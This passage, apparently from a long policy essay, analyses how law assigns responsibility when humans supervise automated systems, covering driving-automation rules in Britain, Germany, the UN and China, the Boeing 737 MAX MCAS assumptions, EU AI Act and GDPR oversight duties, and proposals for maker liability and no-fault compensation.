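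The most doubtful of these assumptions is that the driver will stay awake. A driver with nothing to do on a dull road may fall asleep even if she tries not to, and the ban on phones removes one thing that might keep her awake. The Department has asked whether it should lift any of the existing bans on other activities, and the risk that drivers will fall asleep is a reason to study that question by experiment.

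If Ruth and Tom had been driving authorised vans of this kind, neither would be guilty of an offence for hitting the lorry, though Tom would still have broken the law on phones. But their vans have only partial driving automation, which relies on the driver watching, so the ordinary criminal law still applies to both of them. The Act protects people from an unrealistic duty to watch, but only when the machine can drive without being watched.

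### A law still waiting to start

Nobody can use the immunity yet. In January 2026 Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* noted that many of the Act's provisions were not in force. The government can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The Department published a draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026) in June, and the consultation closed in September.

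The draft sets the standard at a careful and competent human driver, which the trade body techUK calls a materially higher bar than the average driver. techUK expects the remaining consultation, on the wider framework, around the turn of the year. The original plan was to hold it in the second half of 2026 and have regulations in place from the second half of 2027, according to TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched*. *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, by the law firm CMS, still gave the second half of 2027 for full implementation, though a late consultation would leave less time to draft the rules.

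One part of the Act will affect drivers who must keep watching. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains that, from 7 January 2027, companies may not use certain reserved terms to market an unauthorised vehicle. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) lists these terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous driving". The worst offenders face up to two years in prison.

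The minister's reason was that misleading marketing can make drivers think they don't need to pay attention. This is plausible, and the plaintiffs in *Benavides v Tesla* argued something similar. But the drivers in the Volvo experiment had heard an accurate account of the system's limits, and more than a quarter still hit the obstacle. Honest names should correct some false beliefs, but they probably won't make it any easier to keep watching an uneventful road.

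### Germany: free to turn away, but ready to perceive

Germany has had a law on Level 3 cars since 2017. Under section 1b of its Road Traffic Act, as reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, a driver using the automation may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay ready to perceive. She is still legally the driver, even though she isn't steering.

According to a paper from the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, the driver must be ready to take over, and must do so without delay if the system asks her to. She must also take over if she recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the automation no longer hold. In German law, "without delay" means without culpable delay, so she has the time a careful person would need.

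The duty to respond to obvious circumstances has no equivalent in the British immunity.

| What the driver of a Level 3 car does | Britain, once the Act applies | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a hazard that only somebody watching the road would see | Immune from prosecution over the driving | No breach, because she may turn away |
| Carries on despite an obvious fault, with no request from the car | Still immune | Breaches her duty to take over |
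| Doesn't respond to a request | Loses the immunity when the period ends, unless the car then fails to deal safely with her silence | Breaches her duty to take over |

The German duty makes sense for a burst tyre or a loud grinding noise, which a person can notice while reading. It is harder to apply to hazards that a person can only see. A stationary lorry is obvious to anyone who looks up, so an injured person's lawyer could argue that the driver should have seen it. Under that reading, drivers would have to keep checking the road even though the law allows them to look away. The better reading is that a circumstance is obvious only if a driver who has looked away, as the law allows, would still notice it.

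The German legislature also did not set the length of the takeover period. The consumer federation vzbv objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), its response to the draft law, that the draft defined neither a "timely" request nor the "intended use" of the system. The Act now requires a sufficient reserve of time but still does not specify how long.

A driver in Germany faces less financial risk from this vagueness than she might elsewhere, because an injured person can claim against the vehicle's keeper without proving fault. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the parliament's research service, says this rule protects accident victims without gaps. It also describes a government bill that would replace the Act's term "highly or fully automated" driving with "automated" driving.

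Few drivers have tested these rules. The research service reports that Mercedes-Benz and BMW, which had approval for Level 3 systems, announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and low demand. The National Law Review, writing about the United States, says some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 because of the liability risk. Congress has passed no statute on liability for self-driving cars, so a late request to take over or a slow response from the driver could expose both the maker and the driver to claims. Both explanations may be true, since a carmaker that expects to pay for crashes will count that among its costs.

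### Ten seconds to take over, five to look up

Many national rules rely on technical regulations that countries agree through the United Nations. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. According to the Department for Transport's call for evidence, the regulation gives a person at least 10 seconds to respond to a transition demand, which is the car's request that they take over driving. If the person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe stop.

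Ten seconds is long enough for most drivers to take the wheel, but not the slowest, and steering takes much longer to settle. The duty to stop matters more than the exact figure. SAE's definition of Level 3 allows a car that can't get itself to safety, but under Regulation 157 the car should stop if the driver doesn't respond. The car must also check that the driver is there by looking for signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. It must treat her as unavailable unless at least two of these signs have confirmed her presence in the last 30 seconds.

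The 10-second rule also limits what the car can leave to the driver. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels about 360 metres in that time. If a lorry comes into view 200 metres ahead, a request to take over will arrive too late to help, so the car has to brake by itself. Its maker can't rely on the driver to react in two seconds instead.

A newer draft UN regulation on automated driving sets no minimum time for drivers to take over. The manufacturer must instead justify a period in its safety case, its written argument that the system is safe. This could produce better periods than one number for every car and road. But manufacturers would like their systems to keep driving as long as possible before asking for help, so the outcome depends heavily on whether regulators demand evidence about slow drivers as well as typical ones.

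Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers systems that still need a driver's attention. When the car detects that the driver has looked away, it must prompt her within 5 seconds to look back at the road, and escalate the warnings if she doesn't respond. If she still doesn't respond, the car must treat her as unavailable and stop.

The regulation thus allows for drivers who stop paying attention, which is more realistic than just telling them to watch. But it also treats a driver who looks up as supervising again. Ford's system used the same 5-second limit, and the driver in San Antonio looked up after two warnings but didn't notice the Honda. A rule about where the eyes point also does nothing about a wandering mind like Ruth's.

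### China's drivers remain drivers

Under Chinese law, the driver is responsible when a car is only assisting. The Supreme People's Court published a guiding case in 2026, which lower courts must take into account, about a drunk man who had switched on his car's assistance system, used a device to imitate hands on the wheel, and moved to the passenger seat. He was guilty of dangerous driving because the system could not replace him as the driver.

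The result would be the same under nearly every theory of blame, because he chose to drink, to get around the monitoring and to leave his seat. The case gives little guidance on a sober driver who tries to watch and fails, though it does confirm the starting point a court would use against her.

Chinese regulators have concentrated on carmakers' claims and on controlled trials. In April 2025, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their assistance systems could do. In December it approved the first two Level 3 models for limited use on particular roads. Shenzhen's local rules, in force since 2022, go further. If an automated car with a driver is at fault in a crash, the driver compensates the victim and can then recover the money from the maker if a defect caused the crash. The victim can be paid before any dispute over the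 software is settled, but the driver has to prove the defect.

### How Boeing counted on its pilots

Aircraft designers have to state their assumptions about people, because the safety calculation uses them. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an airliner, engineers classify each possible failure by how much harm it would do, which depends partly on what they think the pilots will do. A failure that would destroy the aircraft may happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. A "major" failure, which adds to the crew's work but leaves a safe margin, may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours.

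Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that moved the tailplane to push the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. Boeing assumed that if MCAS did this by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem, pull back, correct the trim and, if necessary, switch the electric trim off. It therefore classed a mistaken activation in normal flight as "major", a rating that allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time.

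In this calculation, engineers accept a less reliable machine because they trust the pilots to handle its failure. The less strict of the two classes allows the failure to happen 10,000 times as often as the stricter one. If pilots can't do what the engineers assumed, the aircraft has that much less protection than it needs, and nothing in the cockpit will show this until the sensor fails.

Two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Indonesia's investigators found that the assumptions about the crew's response were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect". Before the first crash, Boeing hadn't told pilots that MCAS existed.

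The NTSB explained in 2019 that Boeing's tests had missed the problem because they made MCAS activate in a simulator without simulating the failed sensor that would set it off. On the real flights, the bad sensor reading also shook the control column to warn of a stall and produced alerts about speed and altitude. The pilots had to find the fault among these alarms, which Boeing's test pilots had not faced.

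Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken activation of MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, and called the result "catastrophic", according to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within 4 seconds. The test pilot was a professional who knew he was in a test, so his slow response should have led Boeing to question that assumption.

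The pilots' defenders can overstate their case. The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, but they were flying too fast to turn the trim wheel by hand, and they switched the electric trim back on. The NTSB, commenting on the Ethiopian report, agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew would have saved the aircraft if they had followed the existing procedures correctly.

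Of the three crews that met the fault, one recovered. This shows that recovery was possible, which might be enough for a court judging an individual pilot. For certification, the right question was how reliably ordinary crews would recover when the fault was unexpected and all the alarms were going off.

### What changed after the crashes

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, to activate only once for each event, and never to overpower a pilot pulling on the column. The FAA also required simulator training. Most of this protection comes from reducing what pilots must do, and the training prepares them for the rest.

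In December 2020, after crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It ordered an expert review of the assumptions that manufacturers and the FAA make about pilots. It also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after two years unless they had a modern alerting system, which helps crews sort urgent warnings from minor ones. When two further versions of the MAX missed that deadline, Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements to the fleet. The exemption kept the cockpits of the different versions alike, which also helps pilots, but it shows that Congress can relax even a rule written in response to fatal crashes to fit a production schedule.

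The FAA revised its rule on safety assessments in 2024. The accompanying guidance still lets manufacturers assume that the crew will respond correctly if they can do so in the time available, without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other tasks. Some assumption like this is unavoidable because no aircraft can deal with everything by itself. The NTSB had asked the FAA to make manufacturers test how pilots respond when all the alerts from a failure arrive together, and how sound the assumption is depends on the quality of those tests.

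### The EU's duty to make people aware

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Makers must also enable those people to "remain aware" that they may have this tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

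These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The technical standards meant to fill in the details were late.

If the clause assumes only that people who know about the bias will resist it, a maker could comply by adding a paragraph to the manual. The evidence for that assumption is discouraging. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI training and still let planted errors through. Knowledge can help a little, since people who had read about possible system errors checked job applications more thoroughly.

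Laux and Ruschemeier see this risk and argue for a stronger reading of Article 14. It requires oversight to be effective, so in their view a notice isn't enough and a maker must take measures that reduce the bias. They also warn that a maker might overdo these measures, for example by displaying so many doubts that reviewers reject good advice. That would harm both the deployer and the people whose applications the reviewers wrongly turned down.

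Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize the clause on automation bias in Article 14 of the EU AI Act for binding only the maker. Makers control the screen and the instructions, but deployers control the workload, the training and the time allowed for each case, which also affect the bias. Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers also have to make their reviewers aware of the bias. On that reading, an employer who gives reviewers ten seconds for each case would struggle to show that it had supported them.

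### Proving that a reviewer was biased

Enforcing the clause will be difficult even if courts accept the stronger reading. Psychologists detect automation bias by comparing many decisions made under different conditions, but a court usually has only one decision that went wrong. Detecting the bias also requires knowing what the right decision was.

Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from hiring. A maker promises that its program will select women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. The program invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. A reviewer who accepts the list may have trusted the program too much, or she may have judged correctly that the numbers were too small to prove anything, since one more woman would have made the rates equal. The maker's threshold also doesn't settle whether the list is discriminatory in law,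 because EU discrimination law relies heavily on context.

They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions and the times recorded for each decision. These records may be more useful than any test for bias. If a reviewer approved 200 applications in ten minutes, she spent 3 seconds on each, and a court could conclude that nobody checked them without needing a theory of her mental state. The records would also show whether her employer had set that pace.

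Another gap is that the Act lets a maker decide for itself that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. This exemption depends on the review being real, but once it applies, Article 14 no longer does, including the duty to help the reviewer resist automation bias.

The Act requires more than awareness for one use, the remote identification of people from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Suppose each reviewer accepts 30 per cent of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 9 per cent. But if they make the same mistakes, because the same two faces look alike to everybody, the figure could stay close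 to 30. Aircraft crews have shown that a second person does not guarantee that mistakes will be caught, so much depends on whether the reviewers work separately.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, and cover other biases too. They think testing each oversight arrangement by experiment could be a gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers will want to impose the cost. A checklist approved by psychologists would be cheaper, but also easier to fill in without changing the oversight itself.

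### When a person only passes on the decision

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee formally approve the automated decision.

The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. A low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

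Under the judgment, what a person contributes to the decision matters more than her formal role. In the ResQu model, a clerk who always follows the score has a causal responsibility of 0, whatever her job title. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet all its duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, with reviewers who know about automation bias, and still be making decisions that count as automated under the GDPR.

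How often a clerk follows the score is an imperfect test, because a careful clerk may agree with it as often as one who accepts it blindly. A court would learn more from whether clerks had other information, had time to consider it, and decided against the score when that information contradicted it.

Article 22 also has wide exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must still offer human intervention to anyone who asks. The reviewer then has the same tendency to accept the machine's answer that made the original safeguard doubtful.

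### Forty-one policies and one assumption

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and government, looked for this problem in 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, as Article 22 does. Others require that an official be free to overrule the algorithm. Still others require "meaningful" human involvement, for example by an official who understands the system and considers other evidence.

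Green argued that all three approaches depend on abilities that people mostly lack. Officials who are free to overrule an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases, and explanations and training have not reliably helped them tell good advice from bad. He also thought the policies did harm. They make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because a person is supposed to catch the mistakes, and they shift the blame from the agency that chose the system to the official who uses it.

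His evidence that people oversee algorithms badly is stronger than his evidence that the policies encourage bad purchases. To show the latter, he would need to know what governments would have bought without the policies. Poor oversight can still be useful. A reviewer who catches a third of the errors spares many people from harm, unless someone has loosened the other safeguards because a human is there, as happened with the 737 MAX.

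Green proposed that an agency that wants to use an algorithm should first have to justify using one at all and show with evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead. If the evidence showed that officials couldn't catch the errors, the agency would have to improve the system, change the job or give up the plan. Having test results wouldn't be enough, since Boeing also had simulator results. The tests would need to include rare errors, ordinary workloads and officials who didn't know when a fault was coming.

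## Who should answer for failures that supervisors cannot prevent?

Tests like those Green proposed would show roughly how many faults supervisors miss, but somebody still has to pay for the harm. When Ruth's van hits the lorry, the lorry driver needs compensation whether or not Ruth could have noticed him. Who pays also affects who has a reason to prevent the next crash.

### Comparing the costs

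Suppose a maker's vans have 100 faults a year, and each does $1 million of harm if the driver misses it. Drivers catch 60. If the law makes drivers liable for the faults they miss, they take a little more care and catch 62. If the maker instead redesigns the van, with clearer warnings and stricter driver monitoring, drivers catch 85. The redesign costs $5 million a year.

| | Faults missed | Harm | Cost of redesign | Total |
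|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 40 | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |
| Drivers liable | 38 | $38 million | $0 | $38 million |
| Redesign | 15 | $15 million | $5 million | $20 million |

Redesigning the van would cost $18 million a year less than threatening the drivers, but Ruth can't do that herself. If drivers are liable for every missed fault, the maker saves $5 million by leaving the van as it is, while drivers, insurers and injured people bear the $38 million.

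The maker has a reason to adopt the redesign even if it pays for only part of the harm. The redesign prevents $23 million more harm than the threat to drivers does, so it pays for itself once the maker bears about 22 per cent of the harm. The 33 per cent that the *Benavides* jury assigned to Tesla would be enough. But if only half of the injured people claimed, the maker would have to pay about 43 per cent of each claim.

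Different numbers would favour keeping liability on the drivers. That would be cheaper than the redesign if any one of these were true:

- the redesign cost more than $23 million a year
- drivers caught fewer than 67 faults after the redesign
- the threat of liability raised the number they caught above 80
- a missed fault did less than about $217,000 of harm.

The accountability experiments had mixed results, so a rise from 60 to 80 seems unlikely for drivers whose minds wander, though more plausible for reviewers who have been skipping a checklist. A legislature can also combine the remedies by requiring the maker to pay for missed faults while still punishing drivers who use their phones.

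### What existing law can do

American courts can already make manufacturers pay part of the cost of an accident. In *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, Robertson (2024) argues that carmakers are probably wrong to call the supervising driver fully responsible. Their marketing encourages people to trust the automation, and product liability law offers a way to share responsibility when that trust is misplaced. In *Automatorts*, Talley (2019) uses an economic model to argue that several familiar negligence rules can handle accidents involving both algorithms and people.

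Brookings' *Products liability and driverless cars* cites electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent skids and has saved thousands of lives without raising insurmountable questions about liability. But nobody has to supervise stability control, so it is a poor guide to liability for cars that share the driving with a person.

The strongest reason for a new statute is to reduce uncertainty about liability. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman (2023) expect that leaving the question to the courts would cause long delays and inconsistent results between states. A maker deciding whether to spend $5 million on a redesign needs to know roughly how much of the harm it will have to pay for.

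### Rules for shared driving

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, have drafted such a statute. It would create a legal fiction called the "computer driver". *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), submitted to Congress, defines this as a computer with sustained control of the steering, whether or not a person has to supervise it, so Ruth's van has a computer driver.

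*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) proposes that a computer driver be considered negligent if it takes less care than an attentive, unimpaired person would in similar circumstances, and that its maker be responsible for that negligence. The injured lorry driver would only have to show that such a person would have braked, and would not have to find the flaw in the software. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) argues that product liability should not be the only remedy for everyday crashes.

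A statute that assigns liability has to name the maker, because a computer can't pay damages. In the Center for Auto Safety's podcast *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, Widen discusses a draft law in Washington State that would make the automated system the driver. He points out that the system "is not a person and has no assets".

Widen and Koopman divide driving into four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. In supervisory mode, which covers Ruth and Tom, they would require effective driver monitoring, and they would require the driver to intervene when she could reasonably be expected to know that she should. The second requirement protects a driver whose car fails in a way she can't see, but it protects Ruth less because the lorry was in plain view. A jury could decide that she should have known to brake, and she would then share liability with the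 maker.

Their protection for a driver who has to take over is clearer, because she could not be at fault as a matter of law during a set part of the transition. Suppose a legislature chose 10 seconds, the period in UN Regulation 157. If a Level 3 car asked its driver to take over and crashed 6 seconds later, she would not be at fault, and no psychologist would need to testify about her reactions. If it crashed after 14 seconds, the court would ask whether she had responded reasonably. The British immunity protects a driver from prosecution, whereas this rule would also limit her liability for damages.

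Ten seconds won't always be enough for a driver to take over. In *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (Jurist, 2023), Widen and Koopman warn that the car might hand over control in an "untenable or unrecoverable position". *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* notes that people can take tens of seconds to respond to complex situations. But a much longer period would also excuse drivers who saw the danger and had ample time to brake.

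Any fixed number also produces different outcomes for similar people. The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026) quotes Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, on the "knife-edge problem" in states that deny compensation to people above a set share of fault. Someone 49.9 per cent at fault may recover a large sum, while someone 50.1 per cent at fault gets nothing. The problem is less severe if 10 seconds is a minimum, because a driver who takes 10.1 seconds loses her automatic protection but can still argue that she acted reasonably.

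Ruth gets no benefit from this period, because her van never signaled her to take over. A legislature could start the period when the van fails to respond to a hazard, but courts would then need reliable records of when that failure occurred.

### Giving the supervisor a workable job

Some lawyers start by asking what an office reviewer or doctor is there to do. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* draws on a list of human roles by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. In a "friction" role, the person deliberately slows the decision down. For example, a judge might write down her reasons before seeing a program's risk score, then have to reconcile any disagreement. In a "resilience" role, the person steps in when the program meets an unusual case, so she needs to know when it has met one.

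These distinctions could help a court decide whether an employer gave its supervisor a workable job. If a bank says its clerk is there to catch errors but gives her only the program's final answer, she can't do the job. Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, calls such a person a "warm body". He argues that a regulator who requires oversight people can't reliably provide is "effectively mandating a breach of duty".

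He proposes duties for the organisations around the supervisor:

- Deployers must design the job for human abilities and train people to deal with the machine's failures.
- Developers must show that their systems are robust and that people can oversee them.
- Both must monitor the system after release and report serious failures and near misses to a central database.

If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer had been negligent. The developer could rebut this presumption by showing that it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

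Htin bases the developer's duty partly on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a developer can make its program easier to check for $2 million, while 1,000 hospitals would each have to spend $50,000, or $50 million in total, checking the original version.

The duties Htin proposes also address a weakness in the Learned Hand formula. A hospital may buy a program because it can find tumours that doctors cannot see. If no doctor can check its answers, the burden of checking is effectively infinite, so a doctor who doesn't check isn't negligent and the patient may get no compensation. Under Htin's approach, the court would also examine the decisions to build and buy the program.

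Experiments support showing people machine failures during training and having them decide before they see the machine's advice. Htin would also require high-stakes systems to show which data influenced the result, but explanations don't reliably help people catch errors. The developer's defence is also weak, because a company can complete every step of a risk management process and still sell a program whose errors reviewers rarely catch. A court could require the company to show that reviewers had caught realistic errors in tests.

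### When nobody can trace the mistake

Giving supervisors more to do can make it harder to find out who caused a harm. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems where a person can only stop the machine, systems where she makes one decision at the end, and systems where she and the machine exchange information repeatedly.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer that a clerk and a program make a loan decision through repeated exchanges, which let the clerk see and influence more of the process. But after 30 exchanges, it may be unclear whether the clerk or the program caused a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility unavoidable. That may be too strong, because an investigator could sometimes change one of the clerk's answers and rerun the program to see whether the result differs.

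English cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, offer a possible model for assigning liability when a mistake can't be traced. Some workers had breathed in asbestos at several jobs and couldn't prove which exposure had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. An employer responsible for half the exposure would pay half the damages, even though its asbestos might not have caused the cancer.

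This would prevent a court from blaming the clerk for everything just because she made the last decision. But exposure to asbestos can be roughly measured, while 30 exchanges about a loan have no obvious common unit. Proportional shares can also leave victims short if a party can't pay. Parliament reversed that part of the ruling for mesothelioma within months, so that victims could recover the full amount from any one responsible employer.

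Chiodo and colleagues argue that the human supervisor should not bear all the liability in any of these systems unless she was malicious or seriously negligent. Their main example is the Tempe crash, after which they say the law failed to hold Uber accountable in any way. This claim overlooks Uber's settlement with members of Herzberg's family, though only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

### Registering AI agents

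A person injured by an AI agent may not know whom to sue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each agent to an identified person or company. Before the agent acts, separate software would check the action against limits written in advance, then allow it, refuse it or refer it to a named person.

Their most useful idea for supervisors is to limit how many decisions reach each one. If too many arrive, the system restricts what the agent can do or requires a second approver. If each decision takes 2 minutes to check properly and a reviewer should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, she can handle 21 an hour. But a deployer allowed to choose the limit could set it at 200 an hour.

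The system would also record the name of the person who gave each approval, "so reflexive approval is attributable". This could make the reviewer a moral crumple zone, with a permanent record of every dangerous action she approved. But the record would also show how quickly the decisions arrived, which could help her prove that her employer had made careful review impossible.

Blycha and colleagues treat strict liability for deployers as an open question. They worry that companies couldn't manage or insure against it without a way to trace what their agents did. They want the developer, the deployer and the other businesses involved to agree in advance how to divide liability, so that insurers can price it. This kind of contract can't remove the rights of an injured person who never signed it, and a large developer could use its bargaining power to push liability onto small customers.

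Their proposal also leaves the quality of human review unchanged, as they acknowledge. They plan simulations to measure how well the safeguards work, so the claim that the safeguards will reduce unlawful acts is still largely theoretical.

### Paying without proof of fault

A legislature could make the maker pay for any harm its machine causes while in control, even if no one was careless. This goes further than existing strict product liability, because the injured person wouldn't have to prove a defect. The lorry driver would only have to show that Ruth's van was driving itself and hit him. If Tom had been reading his phone, the maker could pay the victim first and then recover part of the money from Tom.

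In the example of the 100 faults, strict liability would make the maker pay the full $40 million, giving it a strong reason to look for the $5 million redesign. Under negligence, it would have that reason only if it expected a court to rule that it should have made the redesign. According to the National Law Review, some American courts have already imposed strict liability for self-driving cars, but no legislature has.

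Htin prefers a negligence standard because it spares developers who take reasonable care. He thinks strict liability would hinder innovation and discourage people from releasing open-source software, since they might have to pay for misuse they can't control. This is a good objection for a volunteer who publishes code, but a weaker one for a company that sells finished vans and can update their software.

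Several companies may have built parts of the same van. Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020), in *Grounding the case for a European approach*, argue that the law should identify a single responsible party in advance. An injured person would then know whom to claim from without having to work out whether the camera or the software had failed.

Under a no-fault scheme, a fund or insurer pays injured people regardless of who was to blame. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* calls for a new system to replace claims for both driver negligence and product defects. It compares the compromise this would require to the one between labour and management a century ago. Under workers' compensation, injured employees generally gave up the right to sue their employer in return for more certain payment.

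The fund's effect on safety depends on how its costs are divided among the makers. Suppose ten makers of equal size split the costs equally. If one of them spends $5 million on the redesign, the fund saves $25 million, but that maker's contribution falls by only $2.5 million, so it loses $2.5 million by making its vans safer. If each maker instead pays for the harm its own vehicles cause, the maker that redesigns its vans saves the full $25 million.

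A no-fault scheme could also make it harder to find out what went wrong. The *Benavides* lawsuit brought out internal Tesla documents and recovered crash data that might otherwise have stayed private. Without lawsuits, the public would depend more on investigators such as the NTSB for such evidence.

### Would supervisors take less care?

Moving liability to the maker might lead drivers to relax further, since somebody else would pay for their mistakes. In the example, the redesign would still be cheaper unless this relaxation cut the number of faults caught from 85 to below 67. Drivers would still risk injury, and the law could still punish them for drinking or using a phone.

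The objection is stronger for office workers, who face no physical danger from what they miss. But their employers can check how they review, and can discipline those who skip steps they had time for. A maker that pays for missed faults also has more reason to notice when supervisors relax and to improve its monitoring.

Some critics worry that nobody will feel responsible. Chiodo and colleagues describe "a dangerous two-way deferral of responsibility", in which people rely on the machine and its designers rely on the people. This already happens under current law, as it did in the design of the 737 MAX. Ruth can still have a duty to watch the road even if someone else pays for the crash. In the drone experiment, participants felt responsible when they had a choice of actions, even though they faced no threat of a lawsuit.

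### Would makers withdraw useful features?

Manufacturers may stop selling a feature that makes roads safer if they have to pay for the accidents that remain. Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, warns that manufacturers' liability could rise even as the total number of accidents falls (2020). He also expects juries to be particularly harsh on unfamiliar AI, awarding larger and more frequent punitive damages.

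Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 crashes a year, each costing $1 million, and their insurers pay. A new feature cuts crashes to 600, but its maker now pays for them. Society saves $400 million a year, but the maker's costs rise by $600 million, so it may withdraw the feature.

However, drivers no longer have to insure against $1 billion of crashes, so they could pay $600 million more for their cars and still be $400 million better off. This works only if insurers lower premiums and buyers take the savings into account. Unpredictable punitive damages would make it harder for the maker to set a price, which is a reason to limit them for makers that tested their systems properly and disclosed the results. If buyers won't pay enough to cover the harm a feature does, it may be right to withdraw it.

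Changing liability only for more advanced systems could make things worse. Bertolini and Riccaboni argue that liability rules influence which technologies spread. If makers pay for crashes at Level 3 and drivers pay at Level 2, makers have a reason to sell Level 2 cars, which require drivers to do the monitoring that people do badly. Widen and Koopman's rules reduce this incentive because they allow a computer driver to be found negligent at either level.

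### How would a court recognise a human limit?

A court can rarely establish whether Ruth could have noticed the lorry. In the economic model in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019), a road user's negligence is the gap between the care she took and a set standard. Ruth's negligence would therefore depend on whether that standard allowed for lapses of attention.

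A legislature could allow for human limits in advance, as the minimum takeover period does, so that each supervisor doesn't have to prove them. For other failures, a supervisor could show that she was sober, had taken her breaks and was looking at the road. The maker would then have to prove that careful people usually catch this kind of fault. The maker is better placed to prove this because it can test the system before selling it and collect data afterwards.

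Some drivers who deliberately daydreamed would escape liability under this rule. But the injured person would still receive compensation if the maker was liable for the van's failure to brake. If the law excused Ruth and left the lorry driver to prove a defect, he could have to pay for a failure that neither of them could prevent.

### Hospitals, armed forces and AI agents

Htin's duties fit hospitals well, because a hospital chooses the program, sets the doctors' workload, and can give them practice with cases the program gets wrong. Strict liability for the maker is harder to apply, because the doctor's judgement and the patient's illness may also have contributed to the harm. No-fault compensation would help patients who can't separate these causes. A minimum response period makes sense only for urgent tasks, such as answering an alarm during surgery.

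In war, injured civilians can rarely sue in practice, so reforms that rely on damages will achieve little unless the state agrees to pay compensation. The duty to give supervisors a workable job is more useful. The Patriot operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If tests showed that people couldn't identify aircraft reliably in that time, the officials who approved the arrangement should answer for it. Blycha and colleagues suggest turning the mission plan into a set of limits that software can check, though they acknowledge that defence use raises special problems. Military secrecy would also make Htin's central database of failures hard to run.

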